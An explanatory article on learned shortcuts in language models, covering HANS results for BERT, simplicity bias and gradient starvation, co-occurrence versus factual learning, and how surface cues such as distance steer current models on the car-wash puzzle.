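# Learned shortcuts in language models and why they are hard to override

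## What is a learned shortcut, and what would it mean to override one?

A learned shortcut is a rule a language model learns in training that links an answer to a surface feature of the question. Training reinforces the rule because it usually gives the right answer, but it fails on questions where the feature doesn't predict the right answer. A model that relies on such a rule can pass its tests and still get an easy question wrong.

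HANS, a test set of English sentence pairs, contains a plain example. One sentence reads "The doctor advised the president", the other "The president advised the doctor", and the task is to say whether the first implies the second. It does not: a doctor can advise a president and get no advice in return. But both sentences consist of the same words, and a model that goes by the words will answer yes. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the paper that introduced HANS, tried BERT, at the time one of the strongest language models, on pairs of this type, where subject and object trade places. BERT's accuracy was 0%. (The doctor and the president themselves come from *The Heuristic Core* (2024), a later analysis of BERT, which uses them to illustrate the swap.)

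### What HANS measures

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older kinds of model on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 labelled pairs, and suspected that the models would learn three rules instead of inference. The lexical overlap rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. The subsequence rule is that a premise entails any unbroken sequence of its words. The constituent rule is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. The rules are nested, so every constituent case is also a subsequence case and an overlap case.

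To test whether models use these rules, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS from thirty sentence templates, generating 1,000 pairs from each. The rules give the right label for half of the templates and the wrong label for the rest. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its scores on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, were as follows:

| Rule | A pair on which the rule fails | BERT, rule gives the right label | BERT, rule gives the wrong label |
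|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

A model that guessed would land near 50% in both columns. BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording or the situation that a model can detect without working the problem out. In this case, the cue is that every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that is often right. The overlap rule is a heuristic because McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right about nine times in ten where it applies. A heuristic is a *shortcut* when a model uses it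 where it does not hold, as in the example of the doctor and the president.

Many of the 261 exceptions are also weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can handle them by learning that negation on one side means contradiction, while still applying the overlap rule elsewhere. Only the other 128 pairs, in a set of almost 400,000, count directly against the rule.

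### Why ordinary test scores hide the problem

Developers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set. A cue that predicts the answer in one set therefore also predicts it in the other, so a model that follows the cue scores about as well as one that understands the question.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow natural-language instructions, puts this in formal terms. Let T be the task that the instruction names, U the visual information that the task requires, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. In training, the task and the cue tend to occur together, so the cue gives some information about the task, and the mutual information I(T; Z) is greater than zero. The intended policy chooses A from U and T, while the shortcut policy chooses A from U and Z. If each task always comes with its own cue, the two policies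 can behave identically, and testing more such cases won't distinguish them. To tell them apart, a tester has to present one task with another task's cue. The swapped sentences in HANS do the same for word overlap.

Crossing also lets us measure how heavily a model relies on the cue. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) subtracts a model's score on items where cue and answer disagree from its score on items where they agree. For BERT on the overlap pairs, the difference is 95 − 16 = 79 points. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of crossed items on which the model gives exactly the answer that the cue points to. This matters when many wrong answers are possible, because some errors have nothing to do with the cue. HANS has only two labels, so every error on a crossed pair matches the cue's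 answer, and the evidence that a model relies on the cue has to come from comparing the two columns.

The difficulty of the HANS pairs does not seem to fully explain BERT's errors. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to 95 crowd workers, who got 76% right, and to three linguists, who got 97%. The pairs are therefore harder than MNLI's for untrained readers. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were in one of these two groups. BERT also seems to have had the necessary grammar, since earlier tests had shown that the same model handles subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information, but that training on MNLI had not done enough to make it use that information for inference. This matters for any attempt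 to change the answer, because an instruction can only draw on an ability the model already has.

The result held up when *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned BERT again. The paper reports 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS as a whole, and 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the overlap pairs that are not entailed. An overall score near 50% could come from guessing or from averaging a near-perfect half with a near-zero half, so the two halves of HANS need to be read separately.

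### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. Psychologists know it from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to solve simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such cases in machine learning under one name, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one case, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

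In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons appeared at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the data perfectly: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule. People bring that expectation with them, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer.

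Du, He and colleagues (2022) surveyed the evidence for text in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. The cues they list are single words (a "never" or a "no" pushes models towards "contradiction"), overlap between two texts, the position of the answer in a passage, and style. They suggest that MNLI's overlap cue arose because crowd workers often seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, extended the idea to tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt.

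The definition and the method of crossing still apply to current systems, but BERT's 16% is out of date. Du and colleagues concentrated on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and noted that larger versions of the same model generalise better. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, still concludes that large language models frequently bypass the intermediate steps using factual associations or surface patterns. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from MNLI's test items and found that GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. These figures are suggestive but hard to interpret, because the models may have used cues in the remaining words or seen the test items in training, and some items may still be answerable without their nouns.

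### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a list of numbers for each position and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. *Attention heads* copy information from some positions to others. For example, a head could add, at a word in the hypothesis, the information that the same word appeared in the premise. The *MLP layer*, made of neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the position's list. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

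In next-token training, the network predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure repeats this over an enormous body of text. Any feature that improves the prediction lowers the error, whether or not a person would call it a good reason. The same is true for BERT, which learned mainly by filling in hidden words. *Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT on MNLI.

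A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes anew for each text.

Researchers often measure a model's preference between two answers in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

log-odds = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely. If P(yes) is 0.99 and P(no) is 0.01, the log-odds are about 4.6; at 0.9 and 0.1 they are about 2.2. An intervention that moves a model from the first to the second has a sizeable effect, but the number of right answers doesn't change because the model still answers yes. Log-odds also equal the difference between the two tokens' scores, which makes it easier to work out how much each head or MLP layer contributes.

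*Ablation* is the standard way to find out which components a behaviour depends on. The researcher switches off a component, or replaces its output with that output's average over many texts, and runs the model again. If the shortcut weakens, it depended on that component. If the shortcut doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or another may do the same job. A *localised weight edit* changes a small, chosen set of weights, and the change persists for every later prompt.

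Researchers can also alter activations without changing the weights. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Multiplying the output of several grammar-related attention heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. The gain is small, and an overall score doesn't show whether the model relied less on overlap or only changed how often it answered yes or no.

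### Defaults, and four ways to override them

A *default* is what a model does when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards something else. Not every default is a shortcut. For example, a chatbot might write programs in Python by default when the user names no language, and nothing is wrong with that. To *override* a default is to get the model to do something else, and there are four main ways to try.

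An instruction in the prompt, such as a warning to check who did what to whom, changes the model's activations but not its weights, so it lasts only as long as the prompt. Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, also works through the text the model reads, but the model writes that text itself before it answers. It can help only if the answer depends on the steps, and models sometimes skip them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found more of this thought-skipping in synthetic arithmetic when a shortcut was available. A localised weight edit targets the components that carry the default, while further training adjusts the weights more broadly, using examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer.

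McCoy and colleagues came close to this last method. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and trained the models on the mixture. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. But they retrained from the start, so the experiment shows how to prevent a shortcut but doesn't test whether later training can remove one.

An apparent override can be a new shortcut replacing the old one. In a variant of the same experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences that did not entail their hypothesis but none that did. BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". To override a shortcut, a model therefore has to answer correctly both when the cue is misleading and when it isn't.

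### Two claims to test

One claim is that repetition makes shortcuts strong. Each training example in which cue and answer agree changes the weights in the same direction, so thousands of these examples would outweigh a few hundred exceptions. MNLI's 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 contradicting pairs fit this claim, but they also fit a rival account that models favour whatever is simplest to learn. Du and colleagues cite reading-comprehension models that had acquired a shortcut within the first few training iterations, before much repetition was possible. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on the same pairs, and the models scored differently. On constituent pairs where the rule fails, BERT scored 16%, a model that received a parse tree of each sentence scored 11%, and a model that read the words in sequence scored 1%. A proper test has to vary the number of repetitions and hold everything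 else fixed.

The other claim is that a network stores a shortcut too redundantly for a small weight edit to remove it. *Redundancy* here means that several components can each produce the behaviour, so it survives the loss of any one. A failed edit is weak evidence of redundancy, because edits also fail for other reasons. The researcher may have chosen the wrong components. The right component may also support correct behaviour, so that removing it harms both (*entanglement*), or later components may change their output and restore what the edit removed (*compensation*). To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to examine what the remaining components do after the edit, as well as the final answer.

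## How does repeated exposure turn a surface cue into a default?

A language model learns a shortcut through the same small corrections that teach it everything else. The size of each correction depends on how wrong the model still is. If a surface cue eliminates most of the errors early in training, later corrections are mostly smaller and do less to teach the model anything better.

### What one training step does

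The *loss* in next-token training is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss by raising that token's score, and the *error signal*, 1 − p, determines how strongly it pushes that score up. The error signal is 0.5 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.05 if it gave 0.95.

Training passes an error signal back through the network, and each weight changes in proportion to the signal that reaches it and to how active its input was. A weight that carries a cue therefore changes only on examples where the cue is present, and a frequent cue's weights are updated many times. If the cue is also predictive, most of those updates are in the same direction and add up.

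A network can learn to rely on a cue only once it computes that cue, so ease of computation matters. Word overlap is easy to compute because an attention head can match identical words directly. The network is slow to start learning a rule that needs several components in sequence, because improving one component hardly lowers the loss until the others work too.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

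Take a task with two equally common answers. A cue points to the right answer in 95% of the training examples, and a harder rule points to it in all of them. Before learning, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the error signal is 0.5 on every example. Every push favours the rule, whose average signal is 0.5. The cue gains on 95% of the examples and loses on the rest:

0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45

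So the rule has a slight advantage at the start. In this example, the network can learn the cue faster than the rule only because the cue is easier to compute.

Suppose it does, and the model comes to give 95% probability to whichever answer the cue indicates. The error signal is now 0.05 where the cue is right and 0.95 where it is wrong. The average signal available to the rule is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

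which is about a fifth of what it was. The cue's own average signal is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, so its influence stops growing. If the model's confidence in the cue rose above 95%, the exceptions would push it down again.

For a cue that is right in a share q of examples, and that the model follows with confidence q, the signal left for the rule is 2q(1 − q):

| Share of examples where the cue is right | Signal for the rule before learning | Signal for the rule once the model relies on the cue |
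|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula, so a thousand examples and a million examples with the same mixture give the rule the same average signal. Repetition still matters, because the model needs enough examples to become confident in the cue, and because each later example strengthens the rule slightly. More training on the same mixture could even let the rule catch up with the cue. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* reports an improvement of this kind, as its title indicates. But if two training sets are the same size, the one with fewer exceptions should produce the stronger shortcut.

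The 95% case is close to the overlap rule in MNLI. If we exclude the exceptions that involve negation, the rule holds for 94% of the pairs it applies to. The comparison is rough because MNLI has three labels and the network also trains on the dataset's other pairs.

### Simplicity bias: the easier feature wins

The worked example treats the cue and the rule as ready-made inputs, but a real network has to build its features as it learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests the same competition between cue and rule in small, real networks. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models, and the paper measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs.

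Each example is a list of 50 numbers, the first of which is the cue. In 90% of examples, the cue falls on one side of zero if the example is positive and on the other if it is negative, so a single cut at zero separates the two classes. In the remaining 10%, the cue is close to zero and unrelated to the label. The cut gets half of these right by chance, so the cue predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. On each of the other 49 numbers, the two classes alternate in seven bands, and six cuts separate them perfectly.

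When the researchers removed the cue, networks with one or two hidden layers learned the bands and scored 100% on new examples. With the cue present, the same networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling the cue's values across examples cut their accuracy to 50%, so they had relied only on the cue. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

The worked example leaves out memorisation. The networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, more than the cue alone would allow, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. Memorising an exception removes its error signal just as learning the rule would. A large network may therefore remove the remaining signal without learning the rule, in which case longer training won't help.

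Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contained one feature that needs a single cut, one with three bands, and noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the simpler feature are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The proof assumes that both features predict the label perfectly, so it doesn't cover the 95% case. It also uses hinge loss, which stops correcting an example once the model gets it right by a set margin, while a language model's loss never reaches zero.

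It is uncertain how far this applies to language. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. Their definition applies to networks with one hidden layer. It is also unclear how counting the pieces of a decision boundary could show whether word overlap is a simpler cue than grammar.

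### Gradient starvation: why the other feature does not catch up

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analysed training data in which one feature is always present and a second appears only in some examples. Once the network detects the frequent feature, the error signal for the rarer one shrinks and the network learns it more slowly. The paper introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this loss of signal, which also occurs in the worked example.

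Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a stronger result for cross-entropy, the type of loss that language models use. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the second. If the first feature is stronger and the examples mix the two, then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature weakens the network's response to the second, even though the second feature itself hasn't changed. The theorem describes the end point of training with a penalty on large weights, so under those conditions training longer would not remove the effect.

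For simplicity, the proof assumes that the network is so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its weights, that the task has two classes, and that only two features interact. A "feature" here is a mathematical direction computed from the network and its training data, and it may not match anything a person would name, such as colour or word overlap.

Pezeshki and colleagues then tested ordinary image networks. In one set of celebrity photographs, hair colour correlates with gender, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training examples. A standard network classified hair colour correctly in 94.6% of test photographs, but in only 40.4% of those of blond men, its worst group. The researchers added a penalty on extreme outputs so that the network would still receive some error signal after learning the easy feature. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while average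 accuracy fell to 91.6%. We would expect this result if overconfidence in the easy feature had kept the network from learning the other one.

Their experiment with coloured digits is less convincing. A standard network scored 23.7% on test images where the link between colour and label was reversed, while a network trained without colour scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it in 80% to 90% of the training images. A network that relied on the more predictive feature would also rely on colour.

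Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it has no errors left to learn chess from. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature still works on new data, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

Unlike these classifiers, language models train on text with many other situations where the harder rule is useful, so a model can learn the rule there even if a cue prevents this in one task. BERT, for example, could tell subjects from objects but still judged entailment by word overlap. In such cases, the cue affects whether the model uses the rule more than whether it has learned it.

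### Common text as a default

The most general regularity in next-token training is that some text is more common than other text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this affects performance on tasks where it should be irrelevant. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. Most of the tasks have a single correct answer that follows from a fixed procedure.

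GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. Its accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Some errors were fluent sentences with little connection to the input. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was about something not being planned from the beginning.

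The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded that same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places but failed when it was 12, and the 13-place cipher is more than a hundred times as common on the internet. In Pig Latin, a children's word game, GPT-4 scored 42% on the most common variant and 23% on a rare one. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the 13-place cipher, it scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones.

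These results fit the idea that repeated exposure creates defaults, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers controlled the test items and could only estimate how often similar text appeared in GPT-4's training data. More frequent tasks may also be easier for other reasons. For example, shifting letters by 13 places gives the same result forwards and backwards, unlike shifting by 12.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained specifically for reasoning. o1 did much better on many of them but showed the same qualitative pattern. Since o1 dates from 2024, the result is weak evidence about the size of the effect in current models.

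### Learning which words go together instead of the fact

A model trained on "The capital of France is Paris" can lower its loss by learning that "Paris" often appears near "France" and "capital". In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested whether models also learn the fact. They invented twenty pairs of facts. In one pair, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

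Researchers wrote two sets of training texts. In one, each fact was stated outright in ten different wordings. In the other, a text gave several cities a colour each and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital without naming the city, so the right city appeared alongside the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored as follows:

| Type of question | Trained on outright statements | Trained on indirect texts |
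|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A test with only the first question would have found no difference. The models trained on the outright statements also failed a negation test. They gave the right city a much higher probability than another city, but that probability barely changed when "not" was added, as in "the capital of Andoria is not". Using a larger model didn't help either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 35.0% on the last type of question after training on the outright statements and 91.2% after training on the indirect texts.

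The two sets of texts correspond roughly to the extremes of the worked example. In the outright statements, co-occurrence always predicts the missing name, so the model has no error left from which to learn the relation. In the indirect texts, co-occurrence doesn't single out any city. But the indirect texts also give the model practice connecting two pieces of information, which may explain part of the gain on the harder questions.

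Zhang and colleagues then undid the fine-tuning layer by layer. After training on outright statements, the model's answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while its multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. A model can therefore hold a weak version of the fact alongside a strong association between the words.

They also cite earlier work in which models named Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada. That work attributes the error to how often "Toronto" and "Canada" occur together in the pretraining data, but the evidence is again correlational.

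### Sentence patterns that stand in for a topic

A cue can be the grammatical pattern of a sentence, meaning its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of cue. If questions about geography usually share a pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography. The paper opens with the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still answered "France".

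To create such a link under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model, at three sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters. The training set had 21,606 examples built around pairs of names from Wikipedia. Each type of relation, such as country or genre, always appeared in its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, like "X has an association with Y", so the words themselves gave no hint of the topic.

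The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the pairs correctly with the pattern from training, but only 40% to 51% of the same pairs with a pattern from another type of relation. When key words in the training pattern were replaced with their opposites, accuracy was still 90% to 93%, but random words in that pattern reduced it to between 13% and 24%. So these models relied heavily on the pattern, but it was not enough by itself, and the question about Paris makes the effect look stronger than it usually is.

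The evidence from models that Shaib and colleagues did not train themselves is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on lightly reworded prompts fell from 69% with "familiar" patterns to 36% with "unfamiliar" ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and a model that was merely inconsistent would also score lower on the patterns where it had failed before. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on the relevant data. They also did not test reasoning models.

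The OLMo experiment shows that fine-tuning can create the link, but not how much exposure this takes, because every relation had exactly one pattern throughout.

### What happens as the number of examples grows

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, came closer to varying exposure. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on sets of 25 to 16,000 MNLI examples and checked when the rules that HANS targets appeared. To do so they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's activations. If the probe does worse on HANS than on MNLI, that suggests the activations reflect the rules. Its accuracy on activations from the second-to-last layer was:

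| MNLI examples used for fine-tuning | Probe accuracy on MNLI | Probe accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |

No gap appears before fine-tuning. BERT's scores at that stage are too close to chance to be strong evidence of this, but DeBERTa, a later model, scored 68% and 70% without fine-tuning, which also suggests that there is no gap at first. The gap appears somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 examples and is about the same size at 16,000. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux describe the sudden fall on HANS at 8,000 examples as hard to explain, and the fall was smaller in the last layer.

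As the training set grew, the model's answers kept improving on MNLI but stayed near chance on HANS, even when the probe could recover the right answer 72% of the time. The network still contained useful information that the model's answers did not reflect.

This supports a role for exposure but doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The researchers trained on every set five times, so a larger set meant both more distinct examples and more training steps. In one case they replaced half of the 16,000 MNLI examples with HANS pairs, and the probe then scored about 83% on both tests. This fits the prediction that exceptions matter even when the number of examples is fixed, though the training set now included the same kind of pairs as the HANS test.

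How much exposure is needed probably also depends on the cue. BERT needed more than a thousand examples before these rules appeared in its activations, but the reading-comprehension models that Du and colleagues describe picked up a shortcut within a few training iterations.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

The BERT experiment traces one set of shortcuts to fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examined a wider range of tendencies and found that pretraining mattered more. The study measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice first described in people. In a test of anchoring, for instance, the model chooses what percentage of a budget to allocate, with or without a preceding question that mentions 74%. The difference between its answers is converted to a score from −1 to 1, where zero means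 no bias.

The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. Models that shared an instruction set should have similar biases if fine-tuning determined those biases, whereas the similarity should be among models that shared a pretrained base if pretraining did.

The models' biases depended more on which pretrained model they started from than on which instruction set they were fine-tuned on. Researchers measured how well each way of grouping the models fitted their bias scores, using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction set gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. All three scores are low, so even grouping by pretrained model doesn't sort the models into tight groups. The same ordering appeared in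 versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

Biases planted in pretraining may not be visible before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after it. T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which fine-tuning brings out. When they swapped the instruction sets, most OLMo models still had a negative score and most T5 models a positive one.

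OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so architecture may account for part of the effect attributed to pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and this may preserve more of the original model's tendencies. The biases of their LoRA models correlated only moderately with those of the fully fine-tuned originals, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The Llama and Mistral results partly address this concern, because the developers of those models used full fine-tuning.

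The experiment also doesn't identify what in pretraining produces the biases. The candidates Itzhak and colleagues list are the composition of the text, its wording, and how developers filter and sample it. To find out whether repetition is responsible, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often a cue appears and how often it fails. Because of the cost, Itzhak and colleagues did not pretrain any models.

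## How strongly do surface cues steer the answers of current models?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon gave four leading chatbots a short puzzle. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The surface cue is the short distance, which is a good guide for most errands but not for one that requires the car. That requirement is a *hidden constraint*, meaning that the question doesn't state it but a reader can work it out from the goal.

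A few days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported the results when Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI models, asked 53 of them the question. On the first try, 42 said "walk". Over ten further tries, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. GPT-5 was right seven times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right all ten times, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

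These are a vendor's figures for one wording of one question, and the same page recommends Opper's product as a remedy. One figure has independent support. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away and got no right answers in 20 trials. Opper also commissioned a poll of 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". The poll gave them only two buttons and no context, so some of the wrong answers may reflect haste.

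A right answer to the question is also weak evidence of good reasoning. On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the next ten tries, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

### Changing the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models favour each answer. The paper first appeared in March 2026. The current version adds a model, two more scenarios and a better benchmark, and puts less emphasis on one of the original main results.

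The researchers measured each model's preference as log-odds, with a positive score meaning it prefers walking to driving. They added the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probability of each answer, so the model wrote no reasoning. They tested seven models with downloadable weights: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the later Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. All of them preferred walking on all six phrasings of the car-wash question except GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving on all six.

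To find out which part of the question mattered, Li and colleagues replaced either the goal or the distance with a blank, a vaguer phrase, or a phrase with the opposite implication. In the March version, they reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal. That range matches the results for the opposite phrases, but those two changes are hard to compare, because the distance grew a thousandfold, from "100m" to "100km", while the goal changed only to buying a coffee. With the vaguer phrases, the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 18.7, and the goal mattered more than the distance for GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio as a qualitative ranking only.

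Their distance sweep is more informative. It varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should matter for the coffee shop, since people can walk to a nearby one and will drive to a remote one, but not for the car wash. A model that fully applied the constraint would therefore produce a falling curve for coffee and a flat curve, always below zero, for the car wash. If it ignored the goal, the two curves would be the same.

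For all seven models, the car-wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but it was lower. The hidden constraint shifted answers towards driving across the whole curve, but the answers still depended on distance.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Average shift for the car wash | Car wash at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | −10.1 | +12.8 |
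| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | −7.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | −2.9 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | −2.0 | +2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.5 | −2.1 |

Take GPT-OSS-120B. At 10 metres it slightly prefers walking to the coffee shop, with log-odds of +0.9, or a probability of about 71% if we count only the two answers. Adding the average shift gives

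0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

which means "drive". The measured score is −2.1, or about 89% for driving. It differs from −1.6 because the shift is an average over all 14 distances.

The same sum for GPT-OSS-20B is 4.6 − 2.0 = 2.6, close to the measured 2.7, and the model outputs "walk" with a probability of about 94%. The constraint shifted the two models' preferences by similar amounts. The larger model answers correctly mainly because its initial preference for walking was much weaker.

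GPT-OSS-120B also gets a similar question wrong, in which the errand is to replace a flat tyre. The constraint shifts its score by only 0.5 on average, so the score at 10 metres is +0.4, which favours walking to the tyre shop.

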